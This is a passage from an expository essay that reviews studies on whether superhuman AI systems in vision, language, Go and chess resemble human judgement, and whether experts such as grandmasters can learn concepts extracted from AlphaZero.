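Unlike the chess study, research on vision has found that as image classifiers improved, they first became more like people and then less. *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans* (Fel, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2022) compared the parts of a photograph that people consider important for recognising an object with the parts that most affected a network's answer. It tested 84 networks on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. A score of 100 per cent would mean that a network agreed with people as well as two groups of people agree with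 each other. The best network, DenseNet121, scored 38 per cent. ConvNext was the most accurate at naming objects, at 85.8 per cent, but scored only 22 per cent for agreement. People picked out animals' faces and the blades of shovels, while networks relied more on the surroundings.

*Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models* (2023) makes the same case for the inferotemporal cortex, a brain region involved in recognising objects. *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (Linsley, Feng and Serre, 2025) brings the evidence together. Networks became better at predicting the responses of neurons in monkeys until they reached about 70 per cent accuracy on ImageNet, and worse after that. In a separate set of recordings, EVA-02, a network from 2023 that outperforms people on ImageNet, predicted neurons' responses no better than a small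 network from 2019.

Fel and colleagues retrained several networks with an extra penalty for relying on different parts of an image than people do. The networks became both more human-like and more accurate, so the earlier loss of resemblance was not necessary for accuracy. The gain in resemblance supports the second premise of the argument, that ordinary training does not reward networks for resembling people.

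More recent studies compare errors. *Error consistency*, written κ, measures whether two observers get the same items wrong more often than their accuracy alone would lead us to expect:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Here agreement means both are right or both are wrong. The two examiners from the first section each get 90 cases out of 100 right. If their errors were independent, they would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82 per cent of cases. If they get the same 10 cases wrong, observed agreement is 100 per cent and κ is 1. If they have no errors in common, observed agreement is 80 per cent and κ is about −0.11.

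Athreya and Malladi (2026), in *More Accurate, Less Human*, tested how well 45 vision models recognised objects from their silhouettes. Thirty-four were more accurate than the human observers. Only four of those were as consistent with people as people were with one another. All four were commercial models from leading developers, and Claude Opus 4.6 ranked highest. The evidence is thin (80 images and ten observers), but it suggests that a system can be more accurate than people and still make mistakes on the same images. Models that resembled people on one visual task often didn't on another, so resemblance has to be checked for each task.

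Attenuating a vision model by blurring its input images can make its behaviour more human-like. Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026) tested this on OpenCLIP in *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*. Blurring lowered the model's accuracy on distorted and altered images from 78 to 72 per cent, the same as people's, and raised its error consistency with people from 0.28 to 0.37, compared with 0.43 between two people. The human observers had seen each image for only a fifth of a second, and the blur removed roughly the fine detail that human vision loses in so short a time. The blur therefore resembled a real human limit, whereas restricting a chess engine to a fixed search depth poorly imitates how people run out of ideas. Heavier blurring made the model's errors less human-like again.

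Wolff and colleagues also show that part of the divergence is arithmetic. A system that makes no errors can't share any with people, so on their test the highest possible consistency falls towards zero as accuracy approaches 100 per cent. They also suspect a deeper trade-off, because a system that outperforms people must be using information that people don't use. The four models that Athreya and Malladi identified are evidence against a strict version of that idea, but most models still fall short of the human standard. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (2026) reports that one person's misclassification of a distorted image predicts another person's response better than it predicts any model's.

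### Language models and reading times

People take longer to read words they did not expect. Researchers measure how unexpected a word is by its *surprisal*, −log p, where p is the probability a language model gives the word in context. Using base-2 logarithms, a word with a probability of one half has a surprisal of 1, and a word with a probability of 1 in 1,024 has a surprisal of 10. If a model's probabilities resemble a reader's expectations, its surprisal should help predict how long the reader spends on each word.

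Earlier work had found that better language models predicted people's reading times more accurately. Oh and Schuler (2022), in *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit*, found the opposite among 17 models from three families. They used data from 181 people who read stories one word at a time and from ten people whose eye movements were recorded as they read newspaper editorials. The smallest model in each family improved predictions of reading times most, and every larger one did worse. The larger models predicted names and other nouns that still slowed people down, perhaps because the models had seen far more text than anyone could read. Oh (2023), in *Transformer-Based Language Model Surprisal Predicts Human Reading Times Best*, found that most models predicted reading times best after training on about 2 billion tokens (words or parts of words)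 and became less accurate with further training.

*N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best* (Michaelov and Levy, 2026) offers an explanation. A reader usually looks at a word for less than a quarter of a second, and the brain has to plan the next eye movement before it has fully worked out how the word fits the sentence. Reading times may therefore depend mostly on simple statistics, such as how common a word is and how often it follows the one before. Michaelov and Levy followed ten models through training and found that the models' surprisal generally predicted reading times best when it was closest to these statistics. The models then learned more complex patterns, which improved their predictions of text but not of eye movements. On this account, the larger models may simply use more context than a reader can before the next eye movement, and do not necessarily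 understand language in a less human way.

The decline isn't universal. In *A Systematic Analysis of the Predictive Power of LM Surprisal in Reading*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained five models of different sizes on the same Chinese text and tested them on three collections of eye-movement data. The largest model predicted reading times best for a detective novel, but was clearly the worst for encyclopedia-style passages. For news reports, a mid-sized model predicted total reading time best. The largest model had only 1.4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), against 66 billion in Oh and Schuler's study, so even larger models might still do worse on the novel.

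A model's internal processing may also be more human-like than its final predictions suggest. In *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally*, Kuribayashi, Oseki and colleagues (2025) calculated surprisal from the intermediate layers of 21 models, as though each layer were the last. The inner layers of large models fitted human data as well as small models did, or better. Earlier layers tended to fit quick responses, such as the first look at a word, while later layers tended to fit slower ones. The comparison may favour large models, because a model with 64 layers offers more chances of a good match than one with six.

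*Surprisal from Larger Transformer-based Language Models Predicts fMRI Data More Poorly* (2025), however, reports that surprisal from larger models also predicts brain activity less well. Lin and Zhu (2025), in *Vectors from Larger Language Models Predict Human Reading Time and fMRI Data*, report a similar decline even for the models' internal representations, after correcting for the fact that larger models supply more numbers to fit the data with. It is therefore unsettled whether large models process language less as people do or differ mainly in the last steps before they make a prediction.

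## What Go and chess players have learned from stronger machines

Serious games of Go and chess leave a record of every move, so researchers can check whether people improve once they have a superhuman system to study. The answer depends partly on what counts as learning. Copying a move means repeating it where the machine played it. Applying it also means recognising new positions where it works and others where it fails. Understanding it means knowing why it works, and so being able to explain it or cope with an unexpected reply. The pupil in the first section who took the pawn on e5 at the wrong moment had copied a trap but could not apply it.

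### Better openings in professional Go

The study with the longest reach is *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023), in which a team led by Minkyu Shin analysed more than 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. The team looked only at the first 60 moves of each game and used a superhuman program to score them:

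decision quality = 100 − (Q(program's move) − Q(player's move))

where Q is the win rate, in per cent, that the program gives a move. If its favourite move has a win rate of 55 and the player's choice has 52, the player scores 97. Average decision quality rose after superhuman programs appeared.

An earlier paper, *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (Shin, Kim and Kim, 2020), shows the timing more clearly. It used nearly the same measure on 1.3 million moves by 357 Korean professionals. The gap between the players and the program barely changed in the 19 months after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, when professionals could see AlphaGo's games but not use the program. The gap shrank markedly after October 2017, when the open-source program Leela Zero became available. Players could then enter any position and see the win rate of each move and the replies the program expected. Professionals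 in military service without access to such programs did not improve.

Shin and colleagues conclude that people learn from a machine's reasoning and not from its actions alone. A simpler explanation may be that Leela Zero gave players more to copy. It recommended a move for any position they entered, while AlphaGo's published games offered few positions to imitate. The timing is good evidence that access to a program mattered, but it doesn't show whether players used that access to copy moves or to understand them.

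Choi, Kang and colleagues (2023), in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, estimated how much professionals' play improved, using 24,973 games from 2015 to 2019. They date the start of access to February 2017, when an update made the Go program Leela, a predecessor of Leela Zero, stronger than any person. Before then, professionals lost an average of 2.47 percentage points of win rate per move in the first 30 moves of a game, compared with the program's best move. Afterwards they lost 0.756 points less per move, a reduction of 30.5 per cent. If these losses can simply be added together, a player saves about 11 points over his or her 15 moves in the opening. Opponents were improving too, so most players would not have won more often.

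### The middle game

The improvement fades as the game goes on. In the Korean data it appeared only in the first 50 moves, and Shin and colleagues saw none in moves 51 to 140. Choi and colleagues found that players under about 27 improved more than older ones. The difference averaged 0.203 percentage points per move over the first 30 moves and 0.050 over the first 180. Multiplying each average by its number of moves suggests that about two-thirds of the younger players' extra gain came from the first 30.

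tuesdaybornwhale, in *Can superhuman AI help us improve?*, takes this pattern to mean that AI has had little effect on how well people play. The author, a competitive Go player, points out that a game usually lasts about 240 moves and that the first 60 almost never decide it. Much of the opening consists of joseki, the standard corner sequences, which players know by heart. In a typical tournament game the author makes no more than five to ten real decisions before move 60. On this reading, professionals have memorised the program's favourite patterns and play no better than before once the patterns run out.

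Some of Choi and colleagues' other results fit this explanation. After Leela's update, the share of moves that matched the program's first choice rose by 3.1 percentage points more among younger players than among older ones, or about one extra match every two games. The difference was 1.8 points when any of the program's top five moves counted as a match. These matches are the most direct sign of copying in the Go studies, although a player who understood the program's choices would match them too. Players also spent less time on the first 30 moves and more on moves 60 to 120, as they would if they were recalling prepared openings.

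### Novelty or memory

Shin and colleagues (2023) instead favor the explanation that the programs prompted players to abandon traditional strategies and explore. They measured a game's novelty as 60 minus the number of the first move that made it differ from every earlier game in their database, so a game that became new at move 7 would score 53.

Players' moves became more novel after superhuman programs appeared, and more novel moves tended to be better decisions. We can't tell from this correlation whether players found the good new moves by exploring or took them from a program, since a move copied from a machine counts as novel the first time a person plays it.

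The team tested whether players had improved only by memorizing the program's moves. If they had, the improvement should have disappeared once a game departed from the program's preferred moves, once it reached a new position, or as the opening went on. It persisted in all three cases.

tuesdaybornwhale replies that these tests would suit chess better than Go. Chess players memorise positions of the whole board, so a new position takes them out of their preparation. Go players memorise patterns for one corner or side at a time, and early in the game these areas hardly affect one another. The author gives the example of a practice game that was new to a database of 80,000 games by move 7. At move 36, neither player had yet made a move that they had not memorised for that part of the board. The early game also tends to offer more than ten moves of nearly equal value, and experts know many of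 them, so departing from the program's first choice doesn't take a player into unknown territory either.

The objection is convincing, and the tests don't rule out memory of local patterns. But using a memorised pattern well can take more than recall. Nate Morse, an American Go teacher whom Lantz interviews in *go lives*, says people expected to end up copying the programs' patterns. He thinks the real lesson was that a player can break off any pattern early if something elsewhere on the board is worth more. Deciding when to break off means applying an idea, but opening scores can't distinguish this from recall, because both produce moves that the program rates highly.

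### The program as judge

All three Go studies score players using a program's win rates, so a player can score well without having learned anything. Shin and colleagues describe a 13-year-old professional who in 2020 admitted using a program during an online tournament match. Over the first 50 moves of that match, the win rates of her moves averaged 1.02 percentage points below those of the program's choices, compared with 2.35 in her other games. The researchers present this as proof that their measure works, and it does detect good moves, but in this match the player had copied them from the program.

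A program's win rate also assumes strong play afterwards, so an opening that gains two points by that measure may be worse when people play it.

Win rates are also hard to interpret because they don't change in proportion to the score. White receives compensation points for moving second. On an empty board, the program on tuesdaybornwhale's computer gives White a 60 per cent chance of winning with 7.5 of these points, but only 44 per cent with 6.5. A one-point mistake therefore lowers the win rate a lot in a close game and very little in one that is already decided. Tuesdaybornwhale argues from this that win rates exaggerate early mistakes, but they could also hide improvement later in the game. If better openings leave games closer at move 60, a middle-game mistake of the same size now lowers the win rate more than it used to. Players could then be making smaller mistakes without any change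 in their average loss of win rate. One way to check would be to measure mistakes in points of territory, which KataGo can estimate.

Game results don't depend on a program's evaluation of the moves. Choi and colleagues found that younger players' chance of winning rose by 2.4 percentage points relative to that of older players after Leela's update, and they attributed 18.9 per cent of this rise to better opening moves. This suggests that professionals gained something useful, although other factors may also have contributed to the younger players' relative improvement.

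A match in 2026 also suggests that at least one player's skill extends well beyond the opening. Shin Jinseo, the world's top-ranked player, played KataGo with a two-stone handicap, worth about 18 points to him, and won two games out of three. Morse, discussing the games with Lantz, says that professionals win only about one in ten casual games against FineArt, another strong program, at the same handicap. In the second game, Shin Jinseo got through a long, complicated corner sequence because he had memorised KataGo's answers. But he then fought the program in the late middle game and won, which he could hardly have done from memory. He won the third game by 11.5 points, giving up only about seven points of his initial advantage. However, the organisers had turned down some of KataGo's handicap settings, and three games by an exceptional player are weak evidence about professionals in general.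 We also can't know how well he would have played without years of studying with AI.

### AlphaZero's ideas in chess

The idea people most often associate with the newer chess engines is advancing the h-pawn, which starts at the edge of the board on the side where the king usually shelters. If it gets far enough, it takes squares away from the opposing king. ChessBase's *How the AI Revolution Impacted Chess (1/2)* says the idea is old, but engines based on neural networks value it much more highly than earlier engines did. Its popularity led to new ideas in several openings. New In Chess describes Magnus Carlsen, then world champion, winning with AlphaZero's h-pawn advance and with pawn sacrifices, and acknowledging the program as an inspiration.

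Carlsen was playing human opponents in positions from his own games, so he was applying the idea and not just repeating AlphaZero's moves. But the evidence is a handful of successful games, which don't show how often players pushed the pawn at the wrong moment. We also can't use them to separate AlphaZero's influence from that of Leela, a chess engine that let players test such ideas at home.

Sadler and Regan's *Game Changer* (2019), a book about AlphaZero's games and developers, was meant partly as teaching material. Sadler, an English grandmaster, compared playing through the games to finding the lost notebooks of a great attacking player such as Alexander Alekhine. This suggests that he found much of AlphaZero's play brilliant in a way chess players already recognised, which would make it easier to learn from.

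Julio González-Díaz and Ignacio Palacios-Huerta make a stronger claim in a paper whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *AlphaZero Ideas* (2022). They treat AlphaZero's arrival as an outside shock and say they provide the first causal evidence that a program trained without human examples affects how people produce ideas. This kind of design can show that players changed what they did after the shock, but it is much less suited to showing that they understood why the new ideas worked.

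An example from a Lichess blog shows how difficult it can be to apply a familiar idea. White would naturally develop a bishop to e3. AlphaZero preferred to put it on g5 first, to provoke Black into advancing the h-pawn one square, before retreating to e3. The resulting position differs from the natural one only in that Black's pawn is on h6 instead of h7. In one line of play, this gives White the advantage, while Black is much better with the pawn on h7. In the blogger's view, people often know the concept and see that it might be relevant, but miss a critical move somewhere in the variations.

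### Training against chess computers

There is better evidence that much older machines affected players' results. Gaessler and Piezunka (2023), in *Training with AI*, studied tournament games from 1970 to 2000. Commercial chess computers went on sale in Western Europe in 1977 but were almost impossible to obtain in the Soviet Union until 1989, so the researchers could compare players in the two regions before, during and after the years when only one had access.

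Access to a chess computer raised a player's rating by about 11 Elo points on average. That lifts the expected score against a formerly equal opponent from 50 to about 51.6 per cent under the Elo formula. The Western players' advantage appeared after 1977 and faded after 1989. Gaessler and Piezunka knew where players lived but not who owned a computer, so the effect on those who trained with one was probably larger.

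Most of these machines were weaker than the best people, and they replied to each move without explanation. Players still got better, which suggests that people can sometimes learn from a machine through practice, without seeing its reasoning. The study doesn't show what the players learned, because their ratings would have risen in the same way whether they had memorised openings or come to understand the game better.

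Players with access to chess computers were less successful at turning an opponent's blunders into wins. Gaessler and Piezunka think this is because computers don't make the careless mistakes that tired or distracted people do, so training against them gave players little practice at punishing such mistakes. They suggest that a machine might be a better trainer if it blundered occasionally.

Relying on the machine may also pose a more general danger. tuesdaybornwhale says that studying with AI constantly tempts players to stop thinking, and describes an acquaintance who credited AI study for his rise to the top rank on a Go server. His games showed that he had consulted a program in every one. This is an anecdote about a cheat, but it illustrates how a player may mistake the program's ability for his own.

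### Who gains, and whether players become more alike

In both games, players benefited only from machines stronger than they were. Chess computers helped only players weaker than the best model on sale at the time, and helped them more where there were few local tournaments to provide human opponents. In Go, Choi and colleagues found no improvement after the 2015 release of Crazy Stone, a program well below professional strength.

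Weaker players therefore tend to gain first. In the 1980s, the spread of chess ratings grew less among Western players than among Soviet ones. Go programs were stronger than every human player from the start, and weaker players gained only slightly more from them than stronger players did. The opening losses of the lowest-ranked professionals fell by up to 49.3 per cent, and those of the top tenth by up to 44.8 per cent. Willingness to use the programs also seems to have mattered. Chinese and South Korean players improved more than Japanese players. According to an expert whom Choi and colleagues interviewed, some Japanese players regarded Go as an art and disliked the programs' intrusion.

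The order may change again when people can use an engine during the game. *Artificial intelligence and the changing sources of competitive advantage* (Krakowski, Luger and Raisch, 2023) compared the same players in ordinary chess, in "centaur" chess, where a person plays with an engine's help, and in tournaments between engines. It concluded that adopting AI made people's traditional competitive abilities obsolete. Someone who has learned a lot from a machine may therefore have no advantage over someone who is simply good at using one.

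It is less clear whether studying with machines makes players more alike. ERIM's *Where AI Is A Game Changer*, a seminar abstract for an earlier version of the chess-computer study, reports that players with access to chess computers used more diverse moves and tried new strategies in important games. But those players could choose from hundreds of models of widely varying strength, while Go professionals now study with a few very strong programs and increasingly match their first choices. The rise in novelty that Shin's team measured doesn't settle the question, because it concerns whole-board positions. Players could all rely on the same few corner patterns that the programs rate highly and still reach a new position in almost every game by combining them differently.

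## Extracting a machine's concepts and teaching them to experts

Players who study with a chess program see the moves it recommends and the replies it expects, but they have to work out the ideas behind them themselves. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) searched AlphaZero's network for ideas that chess players might lack, turned each one into a handful of puzzles, and tested whether four grandmasters could learn from the puzzles. The paper later appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*.

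### Knowledge that only the machine has

Schut and colleagues looked for chess knowledge that AlphaZero has and people lack. This excludes what both know, such as the worth of a rook, and what only people know, such as which openings a particular rival dislikes. They use "knowledge" loosely to mean anything the network represents internally and can use to choose a move.

Earlier work by several of the same researchers had found familiar chess concepts in AlphaZero's network. Most research on the inner workings of neural networks looks for such concepts, which people and machines share. The researchers think people who study the program's games by eye have the same bias, because they tend to notice patterns they can already name, such as the advance of the h-pawn.

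A program can be superhuman because it calculates more than people can, because it combines familiar ideas in new ways, or because it uses ideas that nobody has had. Nobody can learn to calculate at a computer's speed, so Schut and colleagues set that advantage aside and count the other two as superhuman knowledge. In an essay on AI and human creativity, Hall and Vold argue more broadly for treating AI as a teacher. They argue that AlphaGo found strategies people did not know they were missing, and that we should try to learn how it won.

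### Finding a concept in the network

When AlphaZero's network receives a position, each layer passes a list of numbers, called *activations*, to the next. The layer the researchers relied on most has 16,384 of them. The researchers define a concept as a unit of knowledge that is useful for a task and stripped of anything irrelevant. They assume that a concept corresponds to a direction, which is a list of weights, one for each activation. Multiplying every activation by its weight and adding the results gives a score for how strongly the concept is present.

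The difficulty is to find the weights for a concept that nobody has named. The method relies on AlphaZero's search, which produces a preferred line of play and many rejected ones. If AlphaZero prefers a line because it gains space, for example, positions along that line should score higher for "space" than positions along a rejected line. The method therefore looks for the weights *v* that

minimise |v₁| + |v₂| + … + |v_d|

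subject to v · z⁺(t) ≥ v · z⁻(t) at every step t

where z⁺(t) and z⁻(t) are the activations at step *t* of the preferred and the rejected line, d is the number of activations, and the dot stands for the weighted sum. The quantity to minimise is the *L1 norm*. Every weight other than zero adds to it, so the solution tends to use few activations and leave out those that don't help to separate the two lines.

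Suppose a layer has only three activations, which are 2, 5 and 1 in the preferred line and 2, 1 and 3 in the rejected one. The first number is the same in both, so it gets no weight. As written, the condition is also met when every weight is zero, so a working version has to require some minimum difference between the scores, say 1. A weight of 0.25 on the second number achieves this. Using the third number instead would take a weight of −0.5. The method keeps the total absolute weight as small as possible, so it uses the second number. If the second number were lower in the preferred line in some other comparison, the method would have to find different weights. That is why Schut and colleagues compare the preferred line with several rejected ones, which branch off at different points.

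For plans meant to prevent something, such as the loss of a piece, the inequality is reversed. If AlphaZero rated two lines about equally, its choice between them may have been arbitrary, so the researchers can leave that pair out.

They tested the method on concepts that people had already labelled. The weights ranked new examples correctly 99 per cent of the time for the presence of particular pieces, 92 per cent for a set of strategic themes and 76 per cent for concepts from Stockfish's evaluation. Pushing AlphaZero's activations in the direction of a strategic theme also made it better at puzzles on that theme, which is evidence that the network uses these directions when it chooses moves. The concepts that the method discovers have no labels, so nobody can check them this way.

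### Choosing which concepts to teach

To find difficult material, Schut and colleagues compared two versions of AlphaZero whose ratings differed by 75 Elo points and kept only positions in which they chose different moves. Many of the directions they found were still useless for teaching, because they represented ideas people already had or applied to only one position.

A concept also had to be teachable, and the researchers tested this on a weaker network before they involved any people. They used example positions, called *prototypes*, in which AlphaZero's preferred line scores higher for the concept than a rejected line at every step. The weaker network was an earlier version of AlphaZero that picked the full program's move in fewer than 20 per cent of the concept's prototypes. The researchers trained it on some of the prototypes by moving its probabilities closer to AlphaZero's, then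 counted how often it picked AlphaZero's move in prototypes it had not seen.

After 50 rounds of training on prototypes, the pupils reached a level that would have taken 10,000 to 100,000 rounds of self-play. Because almost any well-played positions might help a weak pupil, the researchers also trained one on random positions from AlphaZero's games, and it improved much less. This stage of the selection removed 97.6 per cent of the candidate concepts.

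The remaining concepts had to be new to people. Schut and colleagues fed the network 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and as many from human games, and recorded the activations. In the main layer, AlphaZero's games varied along 8,269 independent directions and human games along 7,857, although the positions themselves were about equally varied. The researchers then tried to rebuild each concept from the directions in each set:

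novelty = error using human games − error using AlphaZero's games

The researchers kept a concept only if human games gave the larger error for every number of directions they used. This removed 27.1 per cent of the concepts that had passed the first test, so about 17 of every 1,000 candidates would pass both.

The novelty test is weaker than it sounds, because it compares what positions from the two kinds of game activate in AlphaZero's network and does not directly measure what players think. A grandmaster might understand an idea but rarely get the chance to use it. The difference in the number of directions is also only about 5 per cent. The puzzles are better evidence that the ideas were unfamiliar, because the grandmasters usually chose other moves before any teaching.

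### Four grandmasters

Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave took part in the study, but the paper keeps their individual results anonymous. Three were rated between 2700 and 2800, and the fourth just below 2700. Each worked on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept in each of three phases. In the first phase, they chose a move in each position and wrote down their thinking. In the second, they saw the same positions again with AlphaZero's move and its predicted continuation. The third tested them on new positions from the same concepts.

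Each player saw 36 or 48 puzzles in all, counting the repeats in the second phase, which makes 12 or 16 per phase. The percentages that Schut and colleagues report correspond to these numbers of puzzles:

| Grandmaster | Before teaching | After teaching | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% | 0, then 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 33% | 58% | 4, then 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 25% | 42% | 3, then 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 38% | 44% | 6, then 7 of 16 |

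Together the four solved 13 of 52 puzzles before the teaching and 24 of 52 afterwards. All of them improved, but the first accounted for five of the 11 extra solutions and the fourth for only one.

### A concept learned and a concept missed

One of the puzzles is the bishop manoeuvre from the last section, in which White's bishop provokes Black's h-pawn into advancing before settling on e3. AlphaZero's analysis includes a line in which White gives up the queen for a knight and a bishop and continues developing. Players sometimes sacrifice a queen for an immediate attack, but here the compensation is long-term and depends on Black's advanced h-pawn, which leaves the king exposed.

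The grandmaster had moved the bishop directly to e3, but after seeing AlphaZero's line called the detour "clever" and explained that the pawn on h6 would give White's pawns something to attack. That is a real reason for the move, but the quoted comment doesn't mention the queen sacrifice, which Schut and colleagues consider the most novel part of the idea.

In another puzzle for the same concept, AlphaZero makes a quiet queen move that stops a black knight from reaching a good square and prepares to push the b-pawn. White's king stands behind that pawn. Players normally avoid moving the pawns in front of their king, and the grandmaster called the advance "not natural".

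The player found none of AlphaZero's four moves for this concept in the first phase and two of four in the third. One was a bishop move that would tie a black rook to the defence of a pawn before White started play on the other side of the board. The other put a black bishop on a better square and prevented White from advancing the f-pawn. Schut and colleagues describe the concept as improving one's own pieces and restricting the opponent's while looking for tactical weaknesses. When they compared its direction with those of labelled concepts, they found the strongest links with space and recapturing pieces.

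The concept that one grandmaster failed to learn involves giving up material for space. In a puzzle from the first phase, White was a pawn down, and AlphaZero advanced the g-pawn in front of its king. The grandmaster found this move and scored a point, but missed the plan behind it, which was to bring the queen to g2 and slowly advance the pawns on that side. In the third phase, AlphaZero advanced the a-pawn. The grandmaster considered this move but rejected it because Black could keep the extra material with a rook move. AlphaZero kept pushing the pawn because it rated the rook as badly placed and Black's pawns as about to become weak.

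Schut and colleagues conclude that the player had not learned the concept and might have needed more examples. They suggest that AlphaZero gives more weight than people do to space and active pieces, and less to material and king safety. The player earned their only point in a position where they had not seen the whole plan, so a player can score without having learned the concept.

### What the scores can support

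The study describes no comparison group of grandmasters who looked at other positions from AlphaZero's games. Such players might also have improved, since seeing a dozen of AlphaZero's solutions could teach a player to look for quiet moves, pawn advances and play on both sides of the board. Schut and colleagues recognised this problem and ran such a comparison when they taught networks, but not when they taught people. We therefore can't tell from the results whether the grandmasters learned particular concepts or a general feel for AlphaZero's style.

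The players also attempted different puzzles before and after teaching, so that they could not rely on memory. The researchers acknowledge that the puzzles varied in difficulty and quality. Each set had 12 positions, so two or three easier ones in the third phase could account for much of a player's gain. Swapping the two sets for half the players would have reduced the effect of such a difference.

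Only AlphaZero's move counted as correct, so a player who chose another move scored nothing, even if it was almost as good. This scoring could also have hidden some learning. In the third phase, the grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then played something else. Schut and colleagues call this overthinking, and suspect that the players had learned the concept but fell back on strategies they knew better.

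The researchers gave different players different concepts because each puzzle takes a grandmaster a long time and they wanted to test as many concepts as possible. As a result, a concept's success or failure may depend on the player who happened to receive it. They also note that the method looks for only one concept per plan, although a plan may rest on several, and that it misses any concept a single direction can't represent. The grandmasters had a fixed amount of time and could not try out their own moves against AlphaZero. The researchers suggest allowing this, which might help a good deal, since a player who prefers another move mostly wants to know what is wrong with it.

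Even a player who has learned a concept may do better without it in tournaments. Schut and colleagues point out that AlphaZero's play doesn't favor quick wins, while people tire and often choose a slightly inferior move that leaves less room for error. The long-term queen sacrifice may therefore be strong under optimal play but a poor choice for a person, even a grandmaster who understands it. The study tested only single moves in positions that the players knew were puzzles.

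The results suggest that four of the world's best players could extend some of AlphaZero's choices to new positions after seeing only a few examples. In the last section's terms, they had begun to apply what they had seen, which is more than copying. Their notes suggest some understanding too, but the researchers did not score explanations.

### Teaching within reach

Been Kim of Google DeepMind, a co-author of the study, showed in 2018 that popular methods for interpreting neural networks did not explain how the networks worked. After a period of doubt, she gave up trying to describe a whole network and set out to teach people at least part of its knowledge, 72news.ru reports. Its account comes from Grace Huckins's book *The Prediction Revolution*, which MIT Technology Review excerpted in November 2026 under the title "AI learns from us. How can we learn from AI?".

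Kim borrowed the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's idea of a *zone of proximal development*, the range of things a learner can do with help but not alone. A beginner would learn little from AlphaZero's queen sacrifice, because seeing the compensation for the queen takes judgements that a beginner can't yet make. Grandmasters can already make most of those judgements, so some of AlphaZero's ideas may be only one step beyond what they know. Teaching a concept to the weaker network was a rough check that some learner could grasp it, though Schut and colleagues admit that teaching a network may be very different from teaching a person.

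This could limit what the method can teach. If a system is so far ahead that experts can't learn any of its ideas directly, a teacher would have to find a chain of intermediate ideas, each learnable once the previous one is understood. The chess study didn't need such a chain because it taught single concepts to some of the strongest players alive.

Teaching with puzzles also avoided having to put the concepts into words. Schut and colleagues cite Kim's earlier argument that people may need a new language to learn concepts that only machines have. The concept that the grandmaster learned shows why words are difficult. "Improving one's own pieces while restricting the opponent's" describes a great deal of ordinary good chess, and nobody could use it to pick out AlphaZero's move. Chess players have short names for ideas they use often, such as "pin" and "fork", and AlphaZero's concept might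 eventually get a useful name too. But a name helps only people who have seen enough examples to know when it applies, so players would probably still need the puzzles.

Science has no obvious equivalent of chess puzzles, according to the excerpt as summarised in Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026), and scientists would probably be unsatisfied with a method they could not fully explain to their peers. A chess player can win with an idea they only half understand, but physicists would not have much to build on if a colleague reliably guessed right answers and couldn't explain how.

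Mario Krenn, who studies the use of AI in physics at the University of Tübingen, expects computers to produce solutions that physicists can't understand, perhaps soon. He finds this unacceptable, because the aim of physics is to understand everything from first principles, but he thinks that tools, perhaps AI systems themselves, could break such solutions into manageable pieces. Asimov Press' *The Legibility Problem* is less optimistic. It argues that AI-made science may be based on concepts that don't correspond to ours, and that breakthroughs may require accepting some loss of legibility.

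Some people may be content to accept this. According to a description of Huckins's book in The Living Library, scientists have already used AI predictions they can't explain to design possible drugs and to help paralysed people speak again. Kim's sense of urgency is partly personal. She told Huckins that she wants her young children to be able to become experts in something and to keep the satisfaction of understanding it deeply.

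### A language model as commentator

If experts need explanations in words, a language model might supply them. Language models play chess poorly, though they are trained on more writing about it than any player could read, and the chess networks that play superbly produce no words. Programmers have tried for years to explain engines' play in words. DecodeChess, a 2017 project, derives explanations from the lines that an engine searches, and other researchers have trained language models on written descriptions of an engine's moves and evaluations.

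Harini, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Collaboration Between a Language and a Non-Language Agent*, argue that a chess engine's written output leaves out too much. It usually lists a few good moves with their probabilities and values. The engine's internal activations also carry information about how the pieces work together, how safe the kings are and what may happen several moves later. Their system, LLAMIA, gives a language model direct access to some of this information.

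The chess half of LLAMIA is a network from Leela, which summarises each position in 1,024 numbers shortly before it produces its output. A small additional network, the "bridge", converts these into 32 items that the language model can process alongside ordinary words. Harini and colleagues first trained only the bridge, until the language model could use the 32 items to name Leela's top move. They then trained the bridge and the language model together, rewarding success at chess tasks that included annotating moves and commenting on whole games. While reasoning, LLAMIA can also query Leela about a position that hasn't arisen, much as a human commentator considers what would have followed an obvious capture to explain why a player avoided it.

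The researchers tested whether the activations made a difference by training an otherwise identical system that received only Leela's written output. LLAMIA earned higher rewards on all six tasks. The text-only system made no progress on commentary during training, and it tended to follow the engine's recommendation whatever the task. People who compared the two systems' commentary preferred LLAMIA's for its strategic insight and the depth of its explanations.

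This is good evidence that an engine's activations contain information useful for commentary that a short list of moves leaves out. It is weaker evidence that LLAMIA can convey concepts found only in the engine, because Harini and colleagues drew their material for whole-game commentary from 1,900 games narrated by Agadmator, a popular chess YouTuber. This material teaches a model to discuss chess as a good human commentator would, using ideas people already have. If Leela's choice of move depends on a concept with no human name, the model may leave the concept out or replace it with a familiar one.

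Listeners might not notice when the commentary gives the wrong reason for a move. Suppose Leela advances a pawn to take a square away from a knight, and the commentary explains that the pawn is starting an attack on the king. A club player might well prefer this fluent, plausible explanation to a correct but awkward one. A preference test can't detect the mistake, but a version of the grandmaster study could. Players would solve a set of positions, read the commentary on them and then try new positions that depend on the same idea. If the commentary had given them the wrong reason, they should do no better than players who had seen only the moves.

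## Machine proofs that can be checked but not yet understood

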